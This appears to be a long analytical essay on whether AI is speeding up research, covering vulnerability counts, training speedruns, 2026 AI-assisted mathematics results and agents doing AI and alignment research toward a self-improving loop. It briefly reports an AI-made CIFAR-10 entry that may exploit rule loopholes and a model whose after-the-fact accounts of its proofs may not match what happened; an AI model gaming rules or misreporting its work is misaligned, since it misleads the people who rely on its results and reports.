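| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | 2026 pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
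| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's role is clearest in the first two rows. AI is credited on 15 of the 36 cURL vulnerabilities and had a confirmed role in 18 of the 39 OpenSSL ones (see note). It is credited on only 11% of Firefox's vulnerabilities and about 1% of Microsoft's, though people may have used AI without saying so. The more serious categories generally grew more slowly. In the first half of 2026, one public count of all vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose by 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may still catch up.

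Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI also helped resolve three problems, one only partly, from well-known lists that predate it. Cunningham and Rush consider this weak evidence of acceleration because such lists are short and solutions are rare.

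They found no clear acceleration in seven long-running series on optimisation. Five of these contain no record-setting improvement credited to a language model:

- The chess engine Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, improved by 13.1% in its 2024 release and 0.6% in 2025.
- MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, still receives improved solutions, but no faster than before.
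- The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia has not changed since October 2023.
- The best theoretical limit on the cost of multiplying very large matrices has barely moved since 2010, and AlphaEvolve's method doesn't affect it.

These five can show that AI hasn't transformed the fields, but they can't show whether it would if people tried harder to use it.

### The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 records

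The other two series measure how quickly people can train a neural network, which makes them more relevant to AI research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) traced where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing research made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contestants adapted made it 3 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. (The factors multiply to about 31.) Invented ideas became more common later, when there was less left to borrow.

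Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI system alongside a person, and by August there was a fifth. METR judged that none of the first four was a deep idea, although many recent human records are no deeper. One AI system noticed that the training code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Nobody has published how much these systems cost to run, how often they failed or how much guidance people gave them.

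To get a fairer comparison, METR (2026) ran six models as independent agents starting from the 78th record, spending up to $10,000 on each. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4%.

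The agents' gains levelled off as spending rose. To explain this, METR suggests that optimisation is like picking apples from a tree. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, and paying for another identical agent doesn't bring the higher ones within reach. People who expect a self-improving loop to fade would predict roughly this pattern, although the newer models could reach higher than the older ones.

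The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents. He would have rejected some because they depended too closely on the exact target. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the chips, but called the changes as a whole "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. METR's comparison with people is rough, but if a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, both agents were about as cost-effective as people over the whole budget, or slightly better.

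Another version of the contest counts training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The two agents in the experiment used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. In a later Prime Intellect test, Anthropic's Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in about nine days, closing about 82% of the gap between its starting point and the human record at the time, 2,600. These are the company's own results, and the models may have seen some of the human solutions in training. METR found this problem when it started agents from an older record.

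In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants race to train a network on a single chip to recognise small images with 94% accuracy. The latest accepted record came from a system made by the company Hiverge, which cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. Another program, made with help from Fable, reportedly takes 1.828 seconds, but the organisers haven't accepted it, and it may exploit loopholes in the rules. Neither improvement is unusually large for this contest.

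It is also hard to tell when any acceleration in nanoGPT began. The record changed little between January and August 2025, then began to fall regularly in September. People using AI without crediting it could have caused that, but so could a few more people entering the contest.

### Why optimisation might lag behind

Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations for the difference between security and optimisation. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing them. Models may also be better suited to finding vulnerabilities, either because companies have trained them more for it or because the problems are different. An old program can contain many separate flaws, whereas each new nanoGPT record has to improve on all the previous ones. The quality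 of the records may also explain some of the difference.

Their last explanation is that AI companies keep their discoveries secret, which is especially plausible for improvements to AI itself. The companies have disclosed a few, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had managed a training process that made its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps develop leading language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than the companies do. A research loop inside a company could therefore have sped up considerably without affecting any of the seven series.

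## Whether language models have produced new concepts

People who expect a self-improving loop to stop think its model will eventually need a concept it cannot form. Counting discoveries can't test this, because a model can settle many open questions with methods it has read about. Better evidence comes from 2026, when language models solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and specialists analyzed some of the solutions to see where the ideas came from.

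### A scale of novelty

A discovery can be new to different degrees:

- A known method gives a new answer, as when someone applies a standard technique to a case nobody has tried.
- Known methods combine into a new construction. The parts were in the literature, but nobody had put them together for this purpose.
- A new definition or method enters a field, and other people use it on further problems.

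Larry Guth and Nets Katz reached the top of this scale when they solved a famous problem about distances between points. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that Guth and Katz's proof brought unexpected tools into the field and led to solutions of many other problems.

Use by others is part of the test because new definitions are easy to produce. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a short script could print a long list of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and he guessed that some would be both new and useful. That wouldn't impress him much, but he would be impressed if a language model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

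The boundaries are blurry. A combination that solves one problem becomes a method once people reuse it, so a result can move up the scale in the months after publication.

### Why the scale is hard to apply

Most or all of the answer may already be in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, notes that if a person published an argument without citing closely related work, readers would assume that the person had found the ideas independently. Readers can't make that assumption about a model trained on much of the literature.

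Experts may also have contributed more than the prompt suggests. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. For example, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that has been open for nearly 170 years. Scientific American reports that Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and found a new result on a related question. Anthropic reports that Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". But two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result, and Anthropic had trained the model.

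Failures usually go unreported. Anthropic gave unusual detail about the same run, in which Claude divided the work among 60 subagents, or copies of itself with separate tasks. Anthropic says that two developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to develop new ideas and could not. But this account covers only one successful run. Announcements might look the same for two very different models, one that solves ten of the 20 problems it attempts and one that solves ten of 20,000.

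People also disagree about what counts as a new concept. When Demski asked for counterexamples to Cole Wyeth's claim that language models had produced no insights, Wyeth replied that proving any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made it up for the purpose. He also described his standard as "conceptual knowledge production". These are different conditions, because a model could prove an old conjecture using existing methods, without producing any new concepts.

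### The unit distance conjecture

Given n dots on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with a spacing of one gives about 2n pairs, but a finer grid can give many more. The number 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²), so in a large grid with a spacing of one, each dot far from the edge has 32 others at a distance of √1,105. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one gives about 16n pairs. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give even more pairs.

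In 1946 Paul Erdős used such grids to get a count that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the count eventually stays below n^(1+ε) as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of dots with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε above zero.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the whole numbers of one number system, the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. He kept this system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an endless sequence of larger number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine commentators, explains that people had missed this because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same bound as before, so there is no sign that a growing sequence would help. The sequence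 was a standard tool in number theory, and mathematicians had already used it to build codes and pack spheres.

The improvement is tiny, but any fixed positive ε disproves the conjecture. In the version that Alon and colleagues worked out, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n^ε reaches 2 only when n has roughly 5 × 10^36 digits.

Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work alone. The model produced the proof in a single attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the explanation. The nine mathematicians found the proof correct and simplified it. For example, the model had used many primes, and Sawin realised that one was enough.

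They differed over how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Thomas Bloom was a little less impressed once he learned that the construction was a natural, though difficult, generalisation of Erdős's. He thought people had missed it because it was unlikely that one person would spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth the effort and know the relevant number theory.

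Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample in about the same time if asked to look for one. Nobody can test that now, but Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and failed, which is some evidence against Wood's view. Tsimerman had thought of using larger and larger ones, but they seemed too hard to work with. He warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Daniel Litt later said that the model "got lucky" in finding a case that experts had tried and missed.

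This counts on the scale as a new combination of known methods. Bloom thought it would have a major effect on the field by showing how much number theory could contribute, but noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

AI systems have also started to use one another's work. An OpenAI preprint from September argued that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points with no unit distance* (2026) adapted the preprint's argument to a different question and credits Anthropic's Claude with the observation that made the adaptation possible.

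### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point of a space to a new place using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that near every point, the map can be undone. Can it then be undone as a whole? The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, said yes. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

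- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A map can be undone near a point if a number called the Jacobian determinant is not zero there. For this map, the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the result which of the three was the starting point. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with a proof assistant within a day or so.

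Blind search would almost certainly not have found the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculated that roughly 1,300 separate terms of the determinant had to vanish. The map's three polynomials can have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. A map that meets all these conditions is therefore extremely unlikely to exist by chance among polynomials of this size.

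Tao explains the simple idea behind it as follows. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the linear and quadratic factors share no root, it stays clear which root belongs to which factor when the product changes slightly. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not as a whole. Surprisingly, with the right restrictions, the set of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

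According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), the first such explanation appeared a day after the counterexample and also came from someone using AI. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extended the construction to every higher dimension. He supplied the main idea himself, and Fable helped with the proofs. The two-dimensional case remains open.

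The model's share of the first discovery is harder to determine. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credited a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautions in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that finding the map took real insight and more than a one-line prompt. The map is a new construction, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether the model or a person saw the structure behind it. The discovery came in an area where AI had seemed weak. Two months earlier, Litt had described AI's effect on his own field, algebraic geometry, as minimal, though he didn't expect that to last.

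### The non-sofic group

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A group, which may be infinite, is sofic if the operations in any finite part of it can be matched to shuffles of some finite set, so that the shuffles combine in almost the same way and different operations get clearly different shuffles. Mikhail Gromov in effect asked in 1999 whether every group is sofic. Mathematicians came to believe that some are not, but found it very hard to show this for any particular group, as a critic of the AI companies explains in Tasmin's *Mathematicians need to act*.

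On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had constructed a non-sofic group, one of ten results the company published together. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People prepared the papers with the model, which then wrote each proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses.

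The main step is to show that if a group G satisfies certain conditions and contains a smaller group J in a particular position, then G can be sofic only if every finite piece of J's multiplication table also appears in some finite group. The model found such a G and J, where J is a well-known group that fails this requirement, so G can't be sofic.

In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) gives the most useful judgement of what is new about the criterion. The criterion builds on results that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom published in 2016 and 2019, and he thinks experts who knew those results could probably have proved it but might never have thought to state it. There are countless ways to strengthen the earlier theorem, and most of the resulting statements are either false or useless. In his view, AI models can "throw things at the wall and see what sticks". Choosing a statement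 worth proving is close to what sceptics say models cannot do, although he suspects that the model succeeded here through persistence rather than good judgement.

Fournier-Facio used the criterion on the evening of the announcement to replace the model's example with one of his own. The criterion was the only mathematics he needed that he had not known two days earlier. Kun and Thom used it in a more robust construction six days later. Of the results discussed here, the criterion is the strongest candidate for the top of the scale, if a criterion that solves further problems counts as a new method.

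People then started to classify non-sofic groups. *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) sorts them into those whose smaller subgroups are all sofic and those that contain infinite chains of ever smaller non-sofic groups. These are new definitions of the ordinary mathematical kind, and they come from its author's earlier work. Other OpenAI results have also led to follow-up work. *A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples* (2026) adapts one of them into a different mechanism for making non-sofic groups, and *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) builds on another, though MathWorld notes that the latter construction still needs independent verification.

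OpenAI first claimed that there had been no progress on the problem for at least a decade, but removed the claim after two days. The Rényi Institute, where Kun works, says the proof relies crucially on his results. The model's writing can make it hard to see what is new. Yuen, a specialist on another of the ten results, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's paper explains routine preparation at length and then introduces the key step without comment. OpenAI published an account of how the model reached each proof, but the model reconstructed these accounts afterwards, so they may not match what happened.

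Proving that non-sofic groups exist may not have required OpenAI's strongest model. In Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a commentator points out that two models already on sale, Sol and Fable, have since proved it too. Their task may have been easier, because the people asking for a proof knew by then that the result was true.

### When nobody fully understands the proof

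The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen, along with a version in Lean. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI says that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

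A dispute over credit began at once. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that the mathematicians on the other side had published machine-checkable proofs. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) described rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from, all of which the company denied.

Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the last, but people have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the formal proof matches the written one. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two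 different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but its place on the scale is unclear, because that depends on an argument that specialists are still trying to follow.

OpenAI's next Millennium claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mathematicians had never proved that the theory is free of contradictions. In late October OpenAI announced a proof, which covers the first half of the prize problem. Five physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean proof, about a million lines long, addressed the right question. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released at the time.

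The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. By his account, the proof applies a known method at enormous length. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such programme, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. The mass gap would therefore be a much better test of whether a model can supply a missing idea.

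### How large a hint an expert would need

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it. He was relieved because he expected a proof to need a major new idea, whereas a search might find a counterexample by luck.

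He suggests measuring this difference by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hint is k bits long, an expert without it could try all 2^k possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof once they have the right hint.

For the unit distance problem, the hint might begin with "look for a counterexample". This chooses between two options, so it provides one bit of information, or more if the expert finds it surprising. An expert who gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The next hints would be to generalise Erdős's number system and then to try a growing sequence of such systems. Gowers thinks the full hint would be fairly short and that the proof by Guth and Katz would have needed a much longer one, though he calls this wild speculation.

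The measure shows what a self-improving loop can and can't reach by repeated guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that trying one hint costs $1. Finding a ten-bit hint then costs about $1,000, but finding a 40-bit hint costs more than $1 trillion. If the 40 bits come as four separate ten-bit hints and a check confirms each one, the cost falls to about $4,000. That saving depends on being able to confirm the early hints. Lean can confirm that an intermediate statement is true, but not that it will be useful, and Fournier-Facio pointed out how many true statements don't help. A new definition is even harder to confirm, since it is neither true nor false and its usefulness may become clear only after a lot of further work.

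This gives sceptics a good explanation of the year's results. A single example settled the question in the unit distance, Jacobian and non-sofic cases, and the Navier–Stokes proof had to exhibit one flow that breaks down. Models are good at looking for examples because they draw on broad knowledge, can keep searching long after a person would get bored, and will pursue ideas that a person would dismiss.

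That explanation doesn't cover all of OpenAI's ten results, which also include new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. To prove such a bound, a model has to rule out every denser packing, which no single example can do. In October OpenAI also claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had proved only up to dimension three. If specialists confirm the proof, the question will be whether it contains the kind of idea that Gowers was relieved not to find in May. He didn't expect his relief to last. He saw no sign that models search for hints less efficiently than people, and he guessed that they would soon also be good at building theories and formulating definitions.

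### Tests that withhold an idea

A model that solves an open problem can't have read the answer, but it may have read the method. A stricter test would be to train a model only on texts from before some idea existed, then see whether it comes up with the idea. Benson-Tilsen has proposed a test of this type, which would remove angular momentum from a model's training data.

He has since become less sure of it. One difficulty is deciding what else to remove. The cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors, makes angular momentum easy to write down, but it came into explicit use long after physicists had studied angular momentum in detail. A model that keeps the cross product has much less left to work out. But removing everything that later grew out of the concept could leave too little physics to learn from. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are spread out over a long history,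 so there is rarely one thing to delete.

A commenter expected that after several suitable problems, a reasoning model without the concept would notice the same quantity recurring and then use it correctly. Benson-Tilsen said that would not surprise him much, and called his original example underspecified. He would therefore learn less from a success than it once seemed. But the test would still have an advantage over the results of 2026, because researchers could run it many times and count the failures.

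### How the predictions have held up

Wyeth's early 2025 claim that language models had proved no theorem anyone cares about is the easiest to check. Whether or not it was right at the time, the unit distance proof and several later results meet the standard he gave Demski. For the same reason, Dwarkesh Patel's question about why models make no discoveries is now much less compelling. One explanation METR offers for this progress is that developers stopped relying on human text alone and began training models directly against checks such as proof verifiers.

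In the 2025 discussion of Wyeth's claim, one participant asked why, if models were so capable, they weren't making progress in mathematics, where checking is easiest. Models are now making progress there. Another participant proposed a harder standard than Wyeth's: whether a model can both produce and recognise real insights at least as often as human scientists. Nobody has measured that. Anthropic's Riemann run comes closest, since Claude chose the question itself, searched 54 papers to make sure the result was new and recommended that a human expert check it. But this was only one run, and the question was close to the one Claude had been given.

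Wyeth also thought models could not do a particular type of thinking at all. The sceptics' best reading is that he was wrong about theorems because he underestimated how many important ones don't require it.

Benson-Tilsen predicted that models would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. That prediction still holds, though by a smaller margin. So far the models have produced constructions, proofs and at least one criterion that others reuse, while in the non-sofic case people supplied the new definitions. He has also roughly agreed with a more specific version, that no useful new concept from a language model would be widely adopted in an existing field within three years. The non-sofic criterion comes closest to an exception. Several papers draw on it, but he could fairly answer that it extends a known theorem and introduces no new object of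 study.

His prediction that models would not do insightful science on their own is harder to assess. Shankar's judgement of the unit distance proof is evidence against it if mathematics is a science and a model works on its own when it produces a correct proof from only a statement of the problem. Physics or biology would be a harder test, because a model can't use a proof verifier to check thousands of ideas in those fields. The mathematical results don't bear on his prediction about training with far less data.

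The moving target that Demski described is a risk here, but Benson-Tilsen reduces it by saying what would change his mind. He would need to see a model make new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them. Nothing described here meets that standard. The standard is demanding, though, and a loop might make a lot of progress with concepts that are worse or rarer than a good scientist's.

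### What a new concept would do to the argument

If models can form new concepts, the main reason for expecting a loop to stop becomes weaker. But such models are also weaker evidence that a limited model is enough to drive the loop, because forming concepts is the ability that was supposed to distinguish general intelligence. If the 2026 results only combine existing concepts in clever ways, they show how far a model can get without that ability, but not that it could continue once the useful combinations run out.

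A model could avoid this difficulty by being inventive in one subject while still falling far short of people in others. Models may already be heading that way in mathematics. For a self-improving loop, however, the subject would have to be AI research, where testing an idea often requires an expensive training run and no proof checker can confirm that the idea is good.

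## How much of AI research current models can do

AI research involves choosing a question, forming an idea, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to trust. A research loop needs all six steps, whether models or people do them, and the output of some steps is much easier to check than that of others.

| Part of research | How someone can check the output |
|---|---|
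| Choosing a question | Wait to see whether the answer proves useful, which can take years |
| Forming an idea | Carry it out, which can take weeks and a lot of computing power |
| Writing code | Run tests, often within minutes |
| Running experiments | Read the logs, which show whether a run finished and used the right settings |
| Interpreting results | Ask an expert, or run further experiments that could prove the interpretation wrong |
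| Deciding what to trust | Repeat the work independently, or wait for mistakes to surface |

### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the original code could be improved, so it doesn't translate into faster training of real models. On the nanoGPT record, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best agent gained only about 1.5%.

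In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving agents two much larger projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and then left the agents almost alone. He estimates that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs rivalled a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features.

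Agents can keep going for this long because they can check their own progress. They write a set of tests, run the program against it, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so it wastes some time but doesn't ruin the project. Being easy to check also makes these tasks well suited to RLVR.

Greenblatt estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, when he had expected only 4 times. He thinks the horizon for 90% reliability is much shorter. These are rough personal estimates, and he didn't reveal what his projects were. Results from a public test also suggest that models can handle long tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI working for 19 days without human intervention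 on one of the largest tasks in Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark.

Greenblatt thinks tasks like these make up only a small part of AI research. They include writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Speeding up a full-size training run often isn't one of them, because checking the result takes expensive experiments and some speedups affect how well the model learns.

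Models have also become good at rerunning experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result shows that a model can run an experiment someone else chose, but not that it can decide which experiments are worth running.

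### Forming ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most careful comparison of research ideas from people and models. It started with ideas for research on language models from an earlier study, some written by experts and others by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts in that study had rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ones, but nobody had tried the ideas out.

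Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, let them choose their preferred topics, and randomly assigned each of them one idea from those topics without revealing its source. People had written 19 of the ideas and the agent had written 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average ratings out of 10.

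| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Once the ideas were tried, the model's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four ratings. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but when each idea is counted once, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that people had better ideas, but it does show that experts rated the model's ideas much higher before they were tried than after.

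In most cases, ratings of ideas before they were carried out were only weakly related to ratings afterward. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to get lower excitement ratings afterward than the others, so choosing by excitement could have done worse than choosing at random. This is a problem for a loop that generates many ideas and carries out only the most promising.

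Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, before models were trained to reason at length, and current models may be much better at this. Checking ideas takes so much labor that repeating the study would require about another 4,400 hours of expert work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) uses a less labor-intensive method, comparing the overall distribution of models' ideas with that of the ideas in published papers. This can show whether models keep returning to the same few themes, but not whether their ideas work.

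In a more recent, informal trial, Greenblatt asked his agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Their progress was limited by their ability to find good ideas, choose among them and decide how long to spend on each.

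### Projects with a score to improve

Automated researchers do much better when they can measure every idea quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

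For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate program. It then posted the result where the other agents could build on it. The rules banned training on the tests or copying a stronger model's answers.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

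The agents reduced all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over in this way.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the contest was uneven in several ways:

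- People had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and never saw a score or had a chance to revise it. The agents revised their methods after every result.
- There were about four human ideas for each behaviour, against roughly 150 scored automated methods.
- Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best would still appear about 8 points above average.
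- For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's other abilities intact.

The results on the unseen benchmark show that luck doesn't explain the agents' success. But the comparison doesn't show whether the agents had better ideas or just made more attempts. If they worked at an even pace, they would have tried at least 20 methods before beating the best human idea. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

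Another experiment compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents that can test so many methods may gain little from a good starting point, particularly when they have already read the relevant research and may abandon the idea they were given. The agents also tended to settle on what the literature favoured. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

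An earlier project at Anthropic had a similar result. Agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger model to perform as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

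One of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the loop in question, because it used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 (156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index) created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 (158). It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably a little high, because it is the best of many attempts and the same test guided the search. The training also improved the model's behaviour, not its ability, so it wouldn't by itself make the next model a better researcher.

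### Projects without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents do research when they aren't given a score to improve. They gave the agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

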